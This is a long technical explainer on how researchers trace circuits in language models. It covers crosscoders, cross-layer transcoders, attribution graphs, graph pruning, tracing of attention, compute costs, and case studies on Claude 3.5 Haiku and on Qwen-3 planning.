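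Every method, including the baselines, scores near zero in the last column. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a transcoder feature adds a small amount to one layer's output and other features can make up for its loss. A correct description of when a feature fires is therefore weak evidence that the feature affects the model's output. In eight of their nine blind studies, the fellows ended by guessing when a feature fires, and in the ninth they judged the feature mostly unreadable. They removed features and measured the effect on the model's answers only in the greater-than analysis.

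## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Redundancy among transcoder features also makes circuits longer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives an example from 18L, Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". When the researchers traced it with a separate transcoder for every MLP layer, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. A person has to read all of these features to learn that the model has detected one word. If one layer's transcoder lacks its copy, the researcher cannot trace the circuit any further back.

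Anthropic addressed this problem with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which one feature can contribute to the outputs of many MLP layers. With a CLT, the Copenhagen chain shrank to features in layer 1.

### Why one feature spans several layers

Writing the same information more than once helps a model preserve it. In many models, including GPT-2 and 18L, the residual stream grows exponentially in length from layer to layer, so normalisation shrinks whatever earlier layers wrote. If the length grew by 20% per layer, a vector from layer 1 would count for only about a sixth as much ten layers later. Heimersheim and Turner, who observed this growth in several model families, suggested that it lets a model outweigh old information instead of deleting it. The model then has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use. When researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer,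 every layer that helps amplify a feature gets its own near-copy of it.

A different reason is cross-layer superposition, which Chen and Olah raised in January 2024. Two neighbouring MLP layers read almost the same residual stream and both add their outputs to it, so they work almost in parallel. A model could therefore split the computation of one feature between them, much as it spreads a feature over several neurons in one layer. This would be natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. A per-layer transcoder would find only part of such a feature in each layer.

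### Crosscoders

The intermediate step was the crosscoder, which Anthropic's team described in October 2024. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, presented it as preliminary work. A crosscoder is a sparse network that reads from several layers and reconstructs several layers, using one shared list of features:

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ · a_ℓ + b_enc)

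â_ℓ = W_dec^ℓ · f + b_dec^ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ and â_ℓ is its reconstruction. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for every layer. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers and a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖a_ℓ − â_ℓ‖² + Σ_i f_i · (Σ_ℓ ‖d_i^ℓ‖)

The penalty on each feature scales with the total length of its decoder vectors, so a feature that writes to four layers is penalized four times as much as one that writes equally strongly to a single layer. This makes the loss comparable with that of a set of ordinary SAEs.

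Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of crosscoders with a hypothetical circuit. Two features are present in five consecutive layers, and from the third layer onwards the model combines them into a third feature. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with many connections between them, most of which only show that a feature persists from one layer to the next, whereas an ideal crosscoder would find just three features.

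To see whether real models have this kind of redundancy, the team trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much training to reach the same loss. But it needed far fewer active features for the same error when the team counted them across the whole model instead of layer by layer.

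Most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers around it, often gradually. Their directions also changed from layer to layer, so a separate decoder vector for each layer is useful. Lindsey and colleagues note that gradual fading is consistent with cross-layer superposition but could also come from amplification. A later paper, *fmxcoders*, reports that standard crosscoders have decoder vectors of similar length across many layers, yet on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. The model therefore does not necessarily build up a feature over many layers just because the feature writes to many layers.

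The basic crosscoder is flawed as a tool for tracing causes because a feature's activation depends on every layer at once, so activity in a late layer can help to "explain" an early one. The team therefore tried causal versions, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. If such a feature is computed in layer 1 and matters in layer 10, a researcher can trace it directly back to layer 1 without following a chain of copies. In the same note, the team reported its first experiments with cross-layer transcoders, its name for a version that predicts MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. The team also warned that the shortened causal account probably differs from what happens in the model.

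### The cross-layer transcoder

Each CLT feature belongs to one layer, where it reads the residual stream just as an ordinary transcoder feature does. Leaving out constants, the feature activations at layer ℓ are

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x_ℓ)

and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} · z_k

The matrix W_dec^{k→ℓ} contains the directions that the features of layer k write into layer ℓ's output. For a model with three MLP layers, this gives

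ŷ_1 = W_dec^{1→1} · z_1

ŷ_2 = W_dec^{1→2} · z_1 + W_dec^{2→2} · z_2

ŷ_3 = W_dec^{1→3} · z_1 + W_dec^{2→3} · z_2 + W_dec^{3→3} · z_3

All the layers train together, so the features of layer 3 only have to supply what earlier features have not supplied. Per-layer transcoders are the special case in which every decoder matrix from one layer to a different layer is zero.

The drawback is a large number of weights. 18L has 17 MLP layers because its first layer has no MLP, so a CLT for it needs 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders. Each feature has nine decoder vectors on average.

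The training loss again has an error term and a sparsity term:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · z_i)

Here y_ℓ is the real MLP output, the second sum runs over the features of every layer, and D_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end. tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. Anthropic had described this penalty, with c set to 4, in its January 2025 notes on training SAEs and crosscoders. With that setting, a feature whose activation times decoder length is 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the penalty, one at 0.5 adds 0.96λ, and one at 2 adds almost exactly λ. The penalty therefore roughly counts active features, whereas the fellows' penalty kept growing with the activation and so pushed strong activations down.

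This also pushes the CLT toward merging chains. Seven strongly active Copenhagen features in seven layers would add about 7λ to the loss, while one feature with seven decoder vectors adds at most λ. The pressure is the same whether the original model merely repeats a feature or does something more complicated at each step.

λ starts at zero and rises steadily throughout training. A small extra term pushes inactive features to become active, because many would otherwise die and never fire again.

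### From a replacement model to one prompt

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions gives a replacement model, in which attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest CLT for 18L, which has 10 million features in total, the two matched about half the time. The test left out tokens that 18L predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. This CLT had an average L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Errors compound from layer to layer, as in the fellows' full replacement of GPT-2 small.

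A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP layer.
2. They swap in the CLT and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values.
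3. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction as a constant.

The result has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the CLT is accurate. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

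The only nonlinear steps left are those of the features themselves, so the input to each feature is a plain sum. An attribution graph is a diagram of these sums. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

contribution of s to t = z_s × Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ · J_ℓ · e_t

The sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads. The matrix J_ℓ adds up the effects of all the routes a vector can take from s to t when attention is fixed, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. If s writes to one layer and the only route is the residual stream, J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged and the formula reduces to the fellows' z_i × (d_i · e_j).

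A program can calculate all the edges into a feature at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that one backward pass through the model from the target feature, with the nonlinear parts held constant, gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on that feature. Their open-source library uses this method with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

### Pruning the graph

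Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The fellows kept their graphs small by searching backwards and retaining the strongest contributions at each step. Anthropic's method first computes a larger graph and then asks how much each node matters to the final output through all routes together. It converts every edge to its absolute value and rescales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of rescaled edges, then A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

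B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output token receives +3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. The rescaled edges are 0.75 and 0.25. An earlier feature R supplies half of P's input and 80% of Q's, but has no direct edge to the output. R's influence is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.575, which is more than Q's 0.25. A search that dropped Q at the first step would miss part of R's influence, and a search that ranked contributions by signed value would probably drop Q because its contribution is negative.

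By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens that are in the graph, not from errors or pruned nodes. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, different settings gave these results:

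| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues also list error nodes as a difference between their graphs and earlier transcoder graphs, but the fellows had already used error nodes. The more important differences from the fellows' method are the cross-layer features and this way of pruning.

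### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph is still hard to read, partly because several features often play the same role. In one case study, 18L completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG)". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to a different spelling or context. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three fed the same later features. The researchers grouped the three into a "supernode".

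With the features grouped, the graph showed a path from each of the last three words to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These features fed into others for "say DA_" and "say DAG". The researchers then reversed the sign of each group's activations in the real model. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group, which was consistent with the graph.

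The groups depend on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They also deliberately left out features that were necessary but dull, and did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explained. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a later pipeline that groups features automatically and typically reduces a circuit to 30–50 named supernodes. This avoids some of the manual work but still leaves many parts for one predicted token.

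### How much the extra layers help

Anthropic compared its CLTs with per-layer transcoders and with 18L's own neurons. To make the neurons sparse, the team set every activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction error at a given L0, on automated interpretability scores and on how often the replacement model's output matched the original's. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the neurons.

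The graphs also became shorter and more complete. The team's replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The rest comes from error nodes. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graph scores, averaged over the team's test prompts, more than any other change in method. The table's figures come from individual examples, with 10 million features in each set of transcoders. The path lengths are from a prompt about capital cities, and the two scores are from one about patent examiners.

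| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal but the replacement scores are far apart, and path length probably explains much of this. If every node gets 20% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are. But only 0.8² = 64% of the influence on a two-step path traces back to the prompt, and only 0.8⁴ = 41% on a four-step path. The CLT's advantage may therefore come more from having fewer steps than from explaining each step better.

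A CLT is also a much larger network than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, so matching feature counts gives the CLT a bigger budget. When Anthropic matched the two for training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about the same on others. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), researchers from five organisations tested the comparison on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave GPT-2's per-layer transcoders four times as many features per layer as its CLTs, so that both had roughly the same number of weights. The CLTs generally still had better replacement scores at the same L0, and they also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, but the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The contributors included Nanda but also several people who had worked on *Circuit Tracing*, so this was not a fully independent check.

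The same tests included skip transcoders as a possible substitute for CLTs. In a set of skip transcoders, a feature's output passes through the linear paths of later layers, so it affects those layers' outputs without the extra decoder vectors that a CLT needs. On GPT-2, the skip paths lowered reconstruction error but did not generally improve the replacement score. A skip path carries forward earlier errors along with earlier features. Both can lower reconstruction error, but only the contribution from features counts toward the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had a net advantage over ordinary transcoders, though a smaller one than CLTs had. The lower error that Paulo and colleagues found with skip transcoders therefore does not reliably show that they produce better circuits.

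Fine-tuning GPT-2's skip transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20. Surprisingly, the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so better predictions from the whole replacement model do not guarantee more complete graphs.

Replacement scores are also hard to compare between studies. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are higher than the scores in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts were different. The advantage of CLTs over per-layer transcoders may not extend to every kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLP layers in an image-recognition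 transformer. The researchers still chose CLTs for the rest of their analysis, because only CLTs have explicit connections from a feature to later layers.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

The fellows' main aim had been to analyse circuits through weights, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* relies on input-independent connections for this. A CLT has such connections too. The one from feature s to feature t is the sum of the decoder vectors that s writes before t reads, multiplied by t's encoder vector:

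V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ) · e_t

Ameisen and colleagues call these virtual weights, and use the term "global weights" for any connection strengths that apply across prompts. When they ranked the virtual weights of an 18L feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

They attribute this to interference. A CLT may have millions of features in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so many pairs of vectors overlap by accident. This overlap appears in the weights as a connection even if the two features are never active together. In a sample of 1,000 features from 18L, a substantial proportion of even the largest positive connections joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Some of these features might be active together on rarer text, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result suggestive,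 not conclusive.

An attribution graph avoids most of this problem because an inactive feature contributes zero, whatever its weights. To get the same benefit across many prompts, the team multiplied each connection by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

weighted connection = V_st × E[z_s · z_t] / E[z_t]

E means the average over a large sample of text. An invented example shows how this works. Over four tokens, a target feature has the activations 2, 0, 0 and 1, and three earlier features connect to it:

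| Earlier feature | Connection | Activations on the four tokens | Weighted connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.5 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 4, 0, 0, 4 | 2.0 |
| R | −3.0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0 |

P has a strong connection but is never active with the target, so the formula gives it a zero. Q ranks first despite its weak connection. For the game feature, ranking connections this way brought up many more that made sense. But R also gets a zero, even though it may be why the target was inactive on the third token. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles inhibition badly. They also found that it gave high values to many extremely small connections. It therefore does more than filter out interference, and the ranking depends heavily on which features tend to occur together.

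The fellows had seen a milder form of the problem in GPT-2 small, where the features with the strongest connections were often not the ones that contributed most on average. Both groups found the weights informative only after combining them with activation statistics.

Weights alone worked better when Anthropic limited the analysis to a narrow task. The researchers gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Features for the individual numbers fed "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These fed features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5.

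The middle group has to exist because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. For any such feature,

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

If both sums on the left activate the feature, at least one sum on the right must activate it too. A feature for "the answer is 5" therefore cannot take its input directly from features for the two numbers. The same limit applies to any network with this form, so the lookup tables may partly reflect the CLT's design.

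Outside such narrow tasks, Ameisen and colleagues found the connections between features hard to understand, partly because of interference and partly because virtual weights cover only the direct path through the residual stream and omit all the information that attention heads move between tokens. The team therefore focused on single prompts, although it regards finding circuits that hold for all inputs as the field's eventual goal.

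That choice limits what a graph can show. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which might show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Goodfire ran into this limit when it used a CLT to study greater-than in GPT-2. Its graph for a war that began in 1711 contained a feature that fires only when the start year ends in a number close to 11. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for the task. Goodfire would have needed graphs for many start years to see the whole mechanism. The fellows, who had used all 100 start years, learned less about any one prediction but could see which range of years each feature covered.

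### Explaining attention

Neither group's method could explain why the model attended to one token and not another. This was a problem even in the acronym example, where "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word mainly affected where the model attended. On other prompts, the omission made the graph useless. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally", and the graph showed only that "Sally" had come from the earlier "Sally".

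Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for filling this gap in July 2025. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying the two residual stream vectors with a fixed matrix. One vector comes from the token that is looking for information, called the query, and the other from a token it might attend to, called the key:

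score = x_queryᵀ · W_QK · x_key

If each vector is a sum of feature directions v_i weighted by their activations z_i, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j z_i · z_j · (v_iᵀ · W_QK · v_j) + terms for constants and errors

Each term shows how much one query feature and one key feature together raise or lower the score. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 pairs, but the researcher can sort them and read the largest.

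In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the team found that the model repeats "Sally" in two steps. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to a title before a name and copy the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular, and so attend to "Sally". When the team removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

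A researcher also needs to know which heads carried each edge in the graph. This is difficult with transcoder graphs, and CLTs do not solve the problem. Two features several layers apart can be connected through long chains of heads. In GPT-2 small, a vector can pass through any of twelve heads or none at each layer. Over five layers, there are 13⁵ possible routes (more than 370,000), before counting the choice of tokens along the way.

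Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders in these graphs with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and can pass through only one head at a time. They had also tried keeping the transcoders and adding sparse features for attention outputs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, however, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

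In return, the researchers could see which heads carried information, a detail the earlier graphs had hidden by adding all the heads together. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, then whether it is red. Fairly similar features on "banana" fed the judgement in both cases, and the main difference was which heads carried the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

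Attribution graphs still don't fully explain attention. A head divides its attention among tokens, so it may attend to one because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can see these negative contributions but have no automatic way to find the important ones. In 2026, Draye and colleagues' library still held attention fixed when computing graphs. OpenMOSS keeps the MLP transcoders and adds a sparse replacement for the attention layers. Neuronpedia can generate these combined graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for attention and a list of the feature pairs that led each one to attend where it did.

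## The difference in scale and what it made possible

Qwen3-1.7B is only slightly larger than the biggest model the MATS fellows studied in 2024. Anthropic's team built its first attribution graphs for 18L and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. The team had far more people, data and computing power than the fellows, but other researchers have since found that some of its best-known results don't require resources on that scale.

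### The resources on each side

The fellows' figures in the table come mainly from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and Anthropic's come from Ameisen and colleagues.

| | MATS fellows, 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3 (two fellows with equal credit and their mentor) | 27 (8 of them core contributors) |
| Time spent | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Funding | AI Safety Support, Long-Term Future Fund, US National Science Foundation; computing from Yale | Company project; budget not disclosed |
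| Models | 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters | 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku; sizes not disclosed |
| Features | 24,576 to 65,536 per transcoder | Up to 10 million (18L) and 30 million (Haiku) over all layers |
| Training tokens | 60 million | About 3 billion (18L) and 16 billion (Haiku) in the largest runs |
| Computing | 0.5 to 3.5 hours on one GPU per run, plus about 200 tuning runs | Not disclosed for its own runs |
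| Released | Code and 12 transcoders for GPT-2 small | Interactive graphs, code for the interface, advice on training |

The public dates are weak evidence of how long either project took, because each group may have worked on transcoders for only part of the time between those dates.

The difference in staff was larger than the difference in author counts. Anthropic's contribution statement has separate headings for infrastructure and the interactive interface, and its acknowledgements credit other teams with training the two models and running the computing cluster. On the fellows' side, Dunefsky wrote the circuit code and ran the case studies himself.

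The fellows' work did not start independently of Anthropic. In their post, they thank Joshua Batson, who co-wrote Anthropic's January note, only for helpful discussions, but in the paper they thank him for "a discussion that inspired us to investigate transcoders in the first place".

### What the computing cost

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a network is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

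Each of the fellows' GPT-2 small transcoders has 24,576 features, and each feature has two vectors of 768 numbers, for a total of about 38 million weights. Training one transcoder on 60 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, and training all twelve takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷.

Ameisen and colleagues don't report how much compute their own runs used, but they estimate how much a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would need for two of Google's open models. For Gemma 2 2B, training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, more than 2,000 times as many as the fellows' twelve transcoders took. The CLT would have about seven times as many features, vectors three times as long and, because of its extra decoder vectors, about seven times as many vectors per feature. It would also be trained on 17 times as many tokens.

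The difference in hours is smaller, probably because the fellows' short runs used their GPU less efficiently. The twelve transcoders took about half an hour each on an A100, or around six hours in total, and the 200 tuning runs would have taken about 100 hours more. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a newer and faster chip. A CLT for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, would take an estimated 3,844 hours.

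The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had six times as many features as the Gemma 2 9B example and was trained on over five times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same width and depth as Gemma 2 9B, its CLT would have taken about 32 times as long to train, or roughly 123,000 H100-hours. The true figure could be very different, since Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's dimensions.

A run of this size also needs different engineering. The fellows streamed their training text and fitted each run on one GPU. Anthropic stored activations from every layer on a distributed file system and split the CLT's features among many processors, which had to combine their partial predictions at each training step. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a model with L layers, a CLT needs L times as much network traffic per processor as per-layer transcoders do. A group without engineers to handle this work may find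 it a bigger obstacle than the price of the GPUs.

### What a larger transcoder improved

Anthropic's smallest CLTs had about 300,000 features in total, nearly as many as the fellows' twelve transcoders for GPT-2 small combined. As the team trained larger ones, reconstruction error fell and the features did better on automated tests of interpretability. The attribution graphs also became more complete, though the gains shrank with each increase in size. The team trained the larger CLTs for longer, so these results combine the effects of more features and more training.

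Some of the extra size was needed just to handle a more complicated model. The largest CLT for Haiku had three times as many features as the largest for 18L and was trained on about five times as many tokens. Its normalised reconstruction error was still nearly twice as high, at 21.7% compared with 11.5%, and it used an average of 235 active features per token, compared with 88. Anthropic therefore had a less accurate account of its commercial model than of its small research model, but working on Haiku let the team study abilities that smaller models lack.

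### Three interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the 30-million-feature CLT to a range of tasks. For each task, they used an attribution graph to form a hypothesis, then tested it by changing the activity of some features in the real model. They chose the labels and groups of features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust these choices to suit the results.

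Their first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A model could memorise this answer or work it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The graph contained both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and a route through features for Texas.

To test the second route, the researchers inhibited groups of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Haiku then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the group that promotes capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

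The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland and found the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because nothing else had changed and Sacramento is the answer that route would produce. Some of the other swaps, involving places that are not US states, needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into this circuit.

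In the second example, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features on the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and activated a "green" feature from another poem, the final word changed only if they intervened on the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" features, and Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

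However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not always choose its rhyme in advance, or the CLT may be missing the features for some words. The 70% figure doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it measures how Haiku responds when the researchers supply the planned word.

In the third example, the researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A group of features for opposites was active in all three languages. When the researchers suppressed this group and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, Haiku produced a suitable synonym in each language. They had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, though the answer started to change at about four times. Since these features also worked on the French and Chinese prompts,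 at least part of the computation does not depend on the language.

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are selected from those successes. The fellows chose the nine features for their blind case studies at random and reported the failures too. This makes their studies a fairer test of how often the method works, even though they had much less data and a simpler model. The Haiku cases are better evidence that particular mechanisms exist in a capable model.

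### Circuit tracing with borrowed transcoders

Researchers can trace circuits without training their own transcoders if someone else has released them. On 29 May 2025, two months after the Haiku study, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in Anthropic's own fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, connected the library to that website so that people could create graphs in a browser.

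As at MATS a year earlier, two fellows did most of the work under experienced researchers. This time the mentors worked at Anthropic, and the fellows were adapting a method the company had already developed. The library is therefore evidence that circuit tracing can run on modest hardware, but not that the method spread without a laboratory's help.

Hanna and colleagues list these ready-made sets of transcoders for the library:

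| Model family | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B, with 524,000 features |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | None listed |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | None listed |
| GPT-OSS | None listed | 20B |

In model names, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. A student can run the main tutorial on a free online GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run Gemma 2 2B. That model is larger than any the fellows studied in 2024.

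The per-layer set for Gemma 2 2B comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*. These transcoders have lower fidelity than the SAEs in the same release, but they were good enough for Anthropic's fellows to use to study multi-step reasoning. The fellows made the larger cross-layer set. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, hosted on Neuronpedia, has about 98,000 features per layer.

Google DeepMind's second release covered much larger models. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, it includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma Scope* project page, the release also includes skip transcoders and CLTs. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) dates the release to December 2025 and has a demo of safety-related features in the 27B chat model.

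Researchers can therefore now use open models to do much of what was unusual about Anthropic's work in early 2025, because a few well-funded groups paid to train transcoders and released them for anyone to use. Training has not become cheap, so outside researchers still depend on those groups' choices. If nobody has released transcoders for a model, outside researchers can't study it this way unless they can afford to train their own.

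### Latent planning in Qwen-3

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders that others had trained to study planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna was again in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each layer had its own transcoder with 163,840 features, or about 6.6 million across the 40 layers of the largest model. With the transcoders already trained, the experiments took about one day on a single H200 GPU, and they could run more slowly on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory.

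The study defines latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word later (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit (backward planning). Hanna and Ameisen do not consider it enough that a researcher can predict the later word from the model's activations. For example, a researcher could do this with a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting does not require a plan.

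Their simplest tests use grammar. In each task, the model has to choose between two forms of a short word, and the right form depends on a word it has not yet written.

| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is or are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
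| el or la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | 411 |

In the first task, every model was usually right on examples that needed "a". This shows little, because "a" is much more common and a model could choose it by default, as the two smallest always did. Performance on "an" improved with size, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of these examples right. The smaller models could often produce the right answer but did not use it in time to choose the word before it. In the counting task, for example, they would write "there are 1 dog".

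The circuits showed why the 14B model chose "an" before "accountant". Features for accountants or accounting were active before the article, and they fed other features that promote "an". The researchers tested this in two ways:

1. On examples that a model had got right, they set the planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell when it was "an" but hardly changed when it was "a".
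2. On examples that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the planning features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help.

The second result suggests that the 4B and 8B models already had a weak form of the mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active when these models got "an" examples wrong than when they got them right.

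Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. When they repeated the interventions but held all the other features at their original values, the effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must have passed through other features, such as those that promote "an". The method did not work well in the Spanish task, where changing the planning features had little effect because the models had few of them.

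The researchers then studied rhyming couplets, using 985 first lines that a larger Qwen model had written. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme, without choosing the rhyming word in advance. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy information about its sound.

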